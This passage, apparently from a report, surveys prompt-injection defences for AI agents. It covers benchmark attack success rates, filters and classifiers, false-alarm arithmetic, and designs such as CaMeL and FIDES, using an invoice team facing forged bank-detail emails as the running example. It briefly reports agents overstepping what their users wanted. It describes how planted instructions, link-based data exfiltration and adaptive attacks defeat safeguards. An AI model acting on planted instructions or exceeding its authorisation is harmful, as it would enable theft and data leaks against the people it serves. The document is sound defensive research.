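The models in the Arena date from 2025, and later ones do better on similar tests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that several developers cite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports 15-attempt rates for other Anthropic models of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had set the benchmark's record in June.

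How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the agent's task and on the protections around the model, such as separate detectors. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that against an agent operating a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In later tests of a browser agent running on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Most of the protection in that product therefore came from outside the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios.

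OpenAI uses a different measure, the share of individual queries in which the model resists. In its own test with GPT-Red, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. OpenAI had also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the test may overstate the model's resistance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, covers a sister model, GPT-6 Sol. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. If the two indirect tests were the same, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5.6, with few failures on direct attacks and more when attacks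 came through tools and outside content.

A more persistent attacker succeeds more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 66% at the attacker's full budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, and it couldn't see the defending model's reasoning. An older automated attack, run for comparison, succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak.

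Newer models aren't always more resistant to planted instructions. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of known attacks in April 2026, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, and that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2, released in November, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes this as a partial fix. That regression concerns users who want harmful help, so it isn't evidence that GPT-6.2 follows planted instructions more often, but it is still a good reason for a company to repeat its own injection tests before moving its agents to a new model.

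### What a small rate means

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The benchmark result was 2.0%, and rounding in the 0.2% figure doesn't explain the difference, so the attempts were not independent. The Opus 4.6 results show this even more clearly. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the reported rate was 78.6%.

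The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success in one scenario out of 30 and no chance in the other 29. The average success rate across all 30 is then 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, as reported for Opus 5. These numbers are invented, and other combinations would fit as well. In this example, an attacker who happens to try the weak scenario has a 60% chance of success within 15 attempts, which can't be seen from the average. A company would do better to find out which of its own tasks is the weak one than to rely on the average.

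The formula also helps compare results that look far apart. Suppose one model resists 99.79% of individual queries and another resists 87% of attackers. If one attacker sent the first model 150 independent queries, it would resist all of them only 73% of the time. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries, though these figures don't show which model is safer because they come from different tests.

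The expected number of successful attacks is the number of hostile messages times the success rate. At 0.2%, 5,000 hostile messages produce ten successes on average. This average holds whether or not the attempts are independent, but dependence affects how the successes cluster. An attacker who finds a message that works can send it to every company using the same model, and all of their agents may fail around the same time.

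However, a benchmark alone can't predict the number of real incidents, because it consists entirely of attacks, while most of the invoice team's mail is honest. If the team received 100,000 emails a year and one in a thousand carried a planted instruction, an attack success rate of 0.2% would mean one success every five years. If attackers sent 10,000 such emails a year, it would mean 20 a year. The success rate would also be different outside the laboratory. It would be lower for crude attacks, like most of the planted instructions Google found on the web, and higher for a thief who spends weeks studying one company to steal a large payment.

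A successful attack also does more harm through some agents than others, so a 0.2% success rate may be acceptable for the mail reader and much too high for the payment agent.

None of these figures covers a forged email that contains only a false account number. If an employee has told the team of agents to handle suppliers' requests, changing the number serves a goal the employee authorised, so even an agent that ranks its instructions perfectly will make the change.

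## Filters that screen what an agent reads and sends

A filter is a separate piece of software that checks text going into or out of an agent. Unlike training, it does not change the model itself, so a company can add a filter to a model that it rents from a developer and cannot retrain.

### How a filter works

An input filter checks what an agent is about to read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's result, and an output filter checks what the agent is about to do, such as sending a message or calling a tool. Either kind usually scores the text, and the company decides how high a score counts as suspicious. The filter can then block the text, remove the suspicious part, add a warning, or let everything pass.

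Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with an input filter and an output filter. The input filter scans tool results and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injection. The output filter is a second language model that checks riskier actions before they run and blocks those the user doesn't seem to have authorised. The agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

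OpenAI uses a narrower output filter called Safe Url in ChatGPT. It detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The filter only has to detect that information is leaving, not judge whether an email was hostile.

In the invoice team, an input filter would sit between the mailbox and the mail reader. Output filters would sit in front of the supplier database, the bank account and the outgoing mail.

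### Marking, classifiers and judges

The technique that takes the least compute is spotlighting, in which the software leaves outside text intact but puts special characters around it so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. A related technique repeats the user's request after the outside text. Like role labels, both depend on the model following the user's request over any instructions in the outside text.

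A trained classifier is a model, usually small, trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. Published classifiers often get nearly perfect scores, but Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that the usual way of testing overstates their performance. Fomin trained a classifier on 18 datasets and measured how often it scored a random hostile text above a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. It did so 99.6% of the time when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and 91.2% when they came from a dataset not used in training. Many of the datasets were entirely hostile or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a text came from.

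Off-the-shelf products did worse in Fomin's tests. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. A detector from ProtectAI caught 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. One from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless texts, so it barely distinguished between the two.

A company can instead ask a general language model to judge the text. The model needs no special training, but its answers depend heavily on how the company words the question. Fomin gave one model four versions of the question. One version caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false alarms, and another caught 93% with 18.9% false alarms. The version that caught 93% flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it useless for the mail reader.

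A judge is itself a language model, so hostile text may influence it too. Anthropic therefore shows its output judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the tool results and the agent's explanations. The judge never receives the emails the agent reads, so they can't influence it, but it also can't check where a detail came from. In the invoice team, for example, it couldn't compare a new account number with the supplier's message.

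Anthropic's judge works in two stages. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reviewed the flagged actions and cut that rate to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, none of which was an attack, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

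Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of how much such checks add. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if the agent took a harmful action, such as sending out sensitive data. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. Against the Claude models, none succeeded with Anthropic's filters on, but only 0.09% succeeded without them, so the filters had almost nothing to catch. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to either company's filters.

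### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents, 10 of them hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it will produce

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

So the company gets about 1,010 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. A 1% error rate sounds low, but there are about 10,000 harmless documents for every hostile one. In general,

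share of alarms that are real = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of documents that are hostile, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Improving d barely helps here, since even a filter that caught all ten attacks would still raise a thousand false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless document in 10,500.

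A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then it misses more attacks. At the rates Fomin measured for Prompt Guard 2, the same 100,000 documents would produce about 400 false alarms, and the filter would catch about four of the ten attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that another detector caught 22.8% of attacks with a 3% false-alarm rate, which it describes as too high for practical use. In this example, that detector would flag about 3,000 harmless documents.

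If the filter blocks whatever it flags, the company loses about a thousand legitimate messages, perhaps including invoices and real changes of bank details. If an employee instead spends five minutes checking each alarm, the work takes about 84 hours. Most companies could spare that time, but it is harder to keep the employee attentive when more than 99% of the alarms are false.

To test people's attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse a coding agent's actions, and replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's own filter blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was making the case for that filter. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so an accounts clerk handling real money might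 be more careful. But if a filter flagged 95% of attacks and a reviewer caught only 13.6% of those, together they would stop about 13% of attacks.

Detectors also tend to raise false alarms on particular kinds of text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of harmless prompts on subjects such as security and instructions to AI models. No score threshold fixed this for any of the three detectors they trained. In one run, their best detector gave about a third of a wider set of difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, so these were not borderline cases. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same way as those examples, but many remained on prompts from public collections.

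Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so a company shouldn't expect a filter to flag a third of its mail. But an accounts department receives warnings about payment fraud and questions from auditors, and a filter may well misjudge those more often than the department's other mail.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the filter does next. In Anthropic's coding agent, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry. A warning on a harmless email may do no harm, whereas holding back a supplier's invoice may delay a payment.

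The invoice team could also run its strictest filter only on requests to change bank details. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 documents are such requests, and five of those are hostile. At the same error rates, the filter would raise about five real alarms and five false ones, few enough for an employee to investigate each properly. The error rates might be higher for these requests, though, because real and forged ones look alike.

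### Filters between an agent and its tools

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two simple filters placed between an agent and its tools. Both are language models that receive the user's original task. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like a planted instruction.

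These filters were compared with several other defences for an agent running on GPT-4o, using AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent followed the planted instruction.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Spotlighting | 72% | 56% | 42% |
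| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| Trained classifier | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The classifier stopped most attacks but also halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On τ-bench, a benchmark of longer customer-service conversations, the agent completed 7% of ordinary tasks with the classifier and 52% without it. The Sanitizer did much better on both benchmarks, but it sometimes removed something the agent needed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine AgentDojo tasks that the agent did worse on with the Sanitizer and found this problem in two of them.

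Bhagwatkar and colleagues take a score of zero successful attacks partly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy. The planted instructions are often rigid and easy to recognise. The benchmarks also had flaws in how they worked. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information the task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attacker. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced attackers' tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 74% to 9%.

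They then built a stronger test that included adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, 30% of attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer, and 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model. The Sanitizer's earlier score of zero had depended on the attackers not adapting. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, including filters, with success rates above 90% against most.

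### When the attack is a plausible lie

Filters have trouble detecting lies, and a better benchmark would not change that. OpenAI reports that input filters don't usually catch fully developed social engineering attacks. If the forged email to the invoice team contains no planted instruction, its wording could be identical to a real supplier's.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support employee who can issue refunds. The employer trains the employee to recognise dishonest customers but expects some to succeed, so it also limits how much the employee can refund. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a person in its position would face.

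In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested classifiers on lies of this kind. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to act. On the measure Fomin used, where 50% is chance, Meta's Prompt Guard scored 43% and Prompt Guard 2 scored 59%.

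This is a somewhat unfair test of the classifiers, which Meta built to detect more obvious attacks. But even a classifier built for this purpose would have trouble if it read only the email, because whether the assistant has permission depends on what its user told it.

### The argument from contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose an approach based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, and conclude that looking for instructions hidden in data is the wrong approach. In this theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's test results may properly go to a doctor, but not to the patient's employer. The norms depend on five things: who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared.

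Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. In a request to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier is both the sender and the subject, the company is the receiver, and the information is an account number. The condition might be that an authorised person at the supplier has confirmed the change. A thief who emails the company gives false answers to some of these questions, and the change would be right if those answers were true.

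They argue that a defender must therefore either admit some hostile flows or block some legitimate ones. Their proof considers two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the supplier sent the request. In the other, a thief did. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, it makes the change with the same probability, p, in both. Its two possible errors are then

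chance of obeying the thief + chance of refusing the supplier = p + (1 − p) = 1

If the agent makes the change 20% of the time, it obeys the thief 20% of the time and refuses the real supplier 80% of the time. Whatever the rate, at least one of these two errors has a probability of 50% or more.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that two such situations exist. In the abstract, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and claim that an attacker can "always construct a context under which a blocked flow appears legitimate". In the appendix, however, they accept that some systems may have no indistinguishable situations, and that further verification can remove the ambiguity. They still expect the ambiguity to be common because attackers can invent endless stories and each method of verification covers only some of them.

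That is a good reason to doubt filters that judge stories, but a weaker reason to doubt a check that doesn't depend on the story. For example, the company could call the supplier on a number already in its records before changing any bank details. Even with an inventive email, the thief would also have to answer the supplier's phone or have changed the number in the records beforehand.

The proof also doesn't account for how often each situation occurs or how much each error costs. If one in a thousand indistinguishable requests came from a thief, approving them all would allow one theft, while refusing them all would turn away 999 suppliers. Which loss is greater depends on the size of the payment, so a company might reasonably approve requests involving small payments and refuse those involving large ones.

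It also doesn't show that a convincing attack takes little effort, because it assumes the attacker can produce one. A separate experiment measured that effort by having an automated attacker try to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't authorised. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with at most 45 emails per scenario, and its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Unrevised emails had worked less than 1% of the time. These attacks can therefore take very little effort, but the attacker had a copy of the assistant's operating instructions, and the assistant had no independent way to check a claim. The experiment didn't test an agent whose company phones the supplier.

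The proof also applies to defences that limit actions. If the supplier-records agent cannot change bank details, p is zero, and both the thief's request and the real supplier's fail. But a limit can require the agent to pass the request to an employee, who can tell the two situations apart by checking. A limit can also reduce the harm from an error. If the company holds the first payment to any new account for a week, the agent may still record the thief's account number, but the supplier has time to complain before the money goes.

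## Agent designs that limit what a planted instruction can do

Training and filters are meant to keep a planted instruction from influencing the model. A company can also assume that some instructions will get through, and build the agent so that a misled model can't do much damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that can harm the system or its surroundings. In the invoice team, changing a supplier's record, paying a bill and sending mail are consequential actions.

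Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a rule written in the prompt is only more text. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that recent work uses several names for the idea that agents become safer when the system's structure enforces its boundaries. In its security guidance for companies, OpenAI also calls for controls that keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

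These limits make an agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from its freedom to decide what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such an agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
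|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can do only what its developers listed |
| Plan then execute | The model settles its list of actions before it reads any outside text | The agent can't change its plan because of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, and a later step combines the answers | Some tasks don't break down into small, separate questions |
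| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while another reads the text and has no tools | The planning model has to handle values it can't see |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, which can call tools and tool-less models | The program must provide for everything the task might need |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on the user's own words |

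In one of their examples, which is close to the invoice team's work, an agent has to search a set of files for this month's invoices and email the information to the accounting department. In a careless design, a single hostile file could make the agent read other files and send their contents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending an invoice.

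Context minimisation guards against manipulation in the user's own prompt. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and, in the same message, try to talk it into a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the software then removes the customer's message so that it can't affect how the agent presents the price.

The plan-then-execute pattern leaves a larger gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one person. A hostile calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says.

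Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because which actions it takes, and in what order, should very rarely depend on untrusted text. This is true of a request such as "tell my colleagues I'm away next week", but less so of "deal with today's mail from suppliers", where the right actions depend on what the suppliers wrote.

### CaMeL

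CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a study with one of CaMeL's designers among its authors, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in the language Python, before anyone has shown it any outside text.
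2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each line. Where a line requires understanding outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no access to the agent's tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and which other values went into it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares those records with the company's policy for that tool, and either makes the call or blocks it.

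The records also list who may receive each value, according to *SPA* (2026), a later design for agents that keep information between requests. A policy can therefore forbid sending a value to anyone not on that value's list, or require that a value come from a trusted source.

Suppose that a single CaMeL agent handles the forged email about bank details, and that an employee has asked it to update this supplier's account number from the supplier's latest message. The privileged model might write:

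```
email = latest_email(supplier)
account = quarantined_model("Find the new account number", email)
update_bank_details(supplier, account)
```

If the email contains a planted instruction to pay an extra invoice, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may well be misled and return a strange value, but it can't add a line to the program, which is already written. Better wording wouldn't help the attacker get around this limit, which is the design's main advantage over training and filters.

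A thief can supply a false account number without adding a line to the program. The program runs exactly as the employee wanted, and its last step saves the thief's number. Only a policy can stop this. The interpreter records that the supplier's name came from the employee and the account number from an outside email, so a policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources will block the change. It will also block a genuine change sent by the supplier, so an employee would have to verify the number and enter it by hand.

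Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how well the separation works without any policies. They adapted the AgentDojo tasks so that a coordinator and several specialists shared the work, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They counted an attack as successful if the agents carried out the planted goal.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
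| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that still succeeded all relied on one agent passing outside text to another, a problem that a single CaMeL agent doesn't have. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL helps protect that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

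CaMeL's drawback was easier to see. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, it reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. Stronger models generally lost less, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve, though five models is a small sample for establishing a trend.

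A company probably can't get the same protection as CaMeL by adding one of its checks to an ordinary agent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, tested a simplified version that derived a policy from the user's request and used it to screen the agent's commands. The attack success rate stayed roughly the same. This version lacked CaMeL's interpreter, which runs a program written in advance, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to the version it tested.

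### Information-flow labels

In Microsoft's FIDES, the agent chooses its actions one at a time, as usual, without needing the whole program in advance, while the software labels everything it handles. Each label has an integrity part, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read the information (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

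When the agent combines two pieces of information, the result gets the more restrictive label:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

permitted readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. Suppose the accounts department and the supplier may read the supplier's email, and the accounts and purchasing departments may read the company's file of negotiated prices. If the agent drafts a reply using both the email and the file, the draft is untrusted and only the accounts department may read it.

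The software then checks each tool call against two kinds of policy. A consequential action may go ahead only if it is based on trusted information, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. FIDES would therefore refuse to send that draft to the supplier, whether an attacker had prompted the attempt or the agent had made a mistake. Policies can also set different rules for different parts of a call. For an outgoing message, a company might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted content.

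If an agent relied on labels alone, reading one email would make everything in its context window count as untrusted, and the software would refuse every consequential action from then on. To avoid this, FIDES borrows from the dual-LLM pattern. It stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model to summarise it, without reading the contents.

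The planning model can still open the variable if it has to, but it can then no longer take most consequential actions. As a middle course, the quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question about the email, such as whether the sender is asking for a meeting. A company's policy can let the agent act on the answer, because a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The zero depends partly on what they counted, because they excluded attacks that only altered text and actions that the policies allowed. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every source of attack in the test. A company using FIDES would have to work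 out for itself which data attackers could use.

The checks were expensive for both kinds of agent. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

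Some of this loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the chat tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent found along the way. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and do what it said, which is common work in an accounts department but is also what the policies exist to prevent.

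### The Rule of Two

Labels and interpreters take considerable engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply on paper. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
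- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own, and its actions should at least require approval from a person or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but property C covers any change the agent can make, so it includes payments and database edits as well as leaks.

Meta's example is an email assistant that could be tricked into forwarding a user's private mail. Its developers can restrict it to mail from trusted senders (removing A), keep private data away from it (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft (removing C). An agent may also change which of these properties it has during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

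A single agent that read suppliers' mail and updated their bank details would have all three properties. The invoice team also has all three, even if each of its agents satisfies the rule. Meta aims to break the whole path from A through B to C, so a company should apply the rule to the team.

The rule is coarse, and Meta illustrates it with hypothetical agents rather than test results. Under the rule, an injection can still make an agent with only A and B give its user false information. Meta treats this as a less serious outcome, but in the invoice team it could lead to a theft.

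### Checking links

Opening a link sends the web address to the site's owner. An attacker who persuades an agent to open an address containing private data can therefore collect that data from the site's logs. Loading an image can leak data the same way, so the user may see nothing.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of reputable sites doesn't solve the problem. Many of these sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

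OpenAI's Safe Url protection checks the exact web address that ChatGPT is about to open. A separate program crawls the public web like a search engine and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address in its records is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. ChatGPT can open such an address automatically. For any other address, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning.

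The protection covers only private data leaking through the address. OpenAI points out that the page behind an approved link may still contain lies or planted instructions. The check would probably interrupt an accounts department fairly often, because suppliers send links to individual invoices, and no public index should contain those links.

### False values and permitted choices

All of these designs protect the choice of action better than the information the action uses. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that sends a colleague a summary of three emails. One of the emails can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the agent will send it because the user asked it to send a summary. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't summarise outside mail for anyone.

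A limited answer can do harm too. If the program checks whether the supplier has confirmed the new account by telephone, a thief can succeed with a false "yes" and no planted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they call branch steering. A program may specify in advance different actions for different tool results, and untrusted data can then determine which action it takes. The researchers don't count this as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, since all of the actions were in the original plan. A company therefore needs a separate policy for each risky branch.

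An attacker also doesn't have to state anything false. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes "judgment manipulation", in which hostile content sways the agent's reasoning without any planted instruction. An agent choosing between two suppliers has to read their offers, and reading them can unfairly influence its choice.

FIDES protects confidentiality only partly, because it tracks the data an agent sends but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent writes to a supplier only when a rival has quoted a lower price. The message may contain nothing secret, but the supplier can still learn something about the rival from receiving it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stricter guarantee would stop an agent that had read anything secret from using almost any tool with publicly visible effects. *The LLMbda Calculus*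 (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, argues that deliberate relaxations like this are what a reviewer should examine.

### Writing the policies and allowing exceptions

A company using CaMeL needs a policy that sets which sources count as trusted, which actions are consequential and who may read what. Without one, CaMeL would save the thief's account number. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies, partly because any set they chose would have been arbitrary and the results would have depended on it.

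The company also needs exceptions, or no supplier could change banks by email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, as when an employee confirms the new account number. Declassification lets restricted data out, as when a manager agrees to send a price list to a supplier. An attacker could exploit any exception, so it matters who can grant one and how much it allows.

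In earlier systems that use labels, an agent that has read untrusted text may be unable to finish its task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tries to make refusals less final. When it refuses an action, it tells the agent what would make the action acceptable, such as completing an earlier step, running the data through an approved cleaning program or getting permission from a named authority. The permission applies to one exact call, so an attacker can't reuse permission for one payment to make a different one.

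APPA also lets an agent create a disposable copy of itself to read untrusted material. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed set, and the original agent keeps its trusted status. In tests on a public benchmark and a set of company workflows, the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a misled copy can still choose a false answer from the fixed set. If the company treats that answer as trusted, the software won't detect the mistake.

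The model should not decide when a policy applies, even if the policy is well written. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) found that agents with carefully specified rules still leaked private information if the model judged whether each rule was relevant. The paper's system, FlowSeal, leaves that judgement to fixed software. It held leaks to between 0 and 3.3% of private items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal reduced task completion much less than FIDES and CaMeL did, though the tests were different and covered only leaks of private data.

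### Asking a person to approve

When a policy can't settle a case, the agent usually asks a person to decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant user could prevent many attacks on an email assistant by reviewing each message before it is sent. Reviewing is fairly easy on a computer screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Even careful reviewers may miss data hidden in a message, and they may approve anything when they are tired. Only 13.6% of testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, which suggests that inattention is a bigger problem than hidden data.

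Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that measurements of how much labels reduce an agent's usefulness should account for the need for human approval. Earlier studies reported that FIDES and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but those studies compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended agent that needed no permission. Many companies require a person to approve every consequential action. Under that rule, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking anyone, while FIDES completed 50.1% because its labels showed that many actions were safe.

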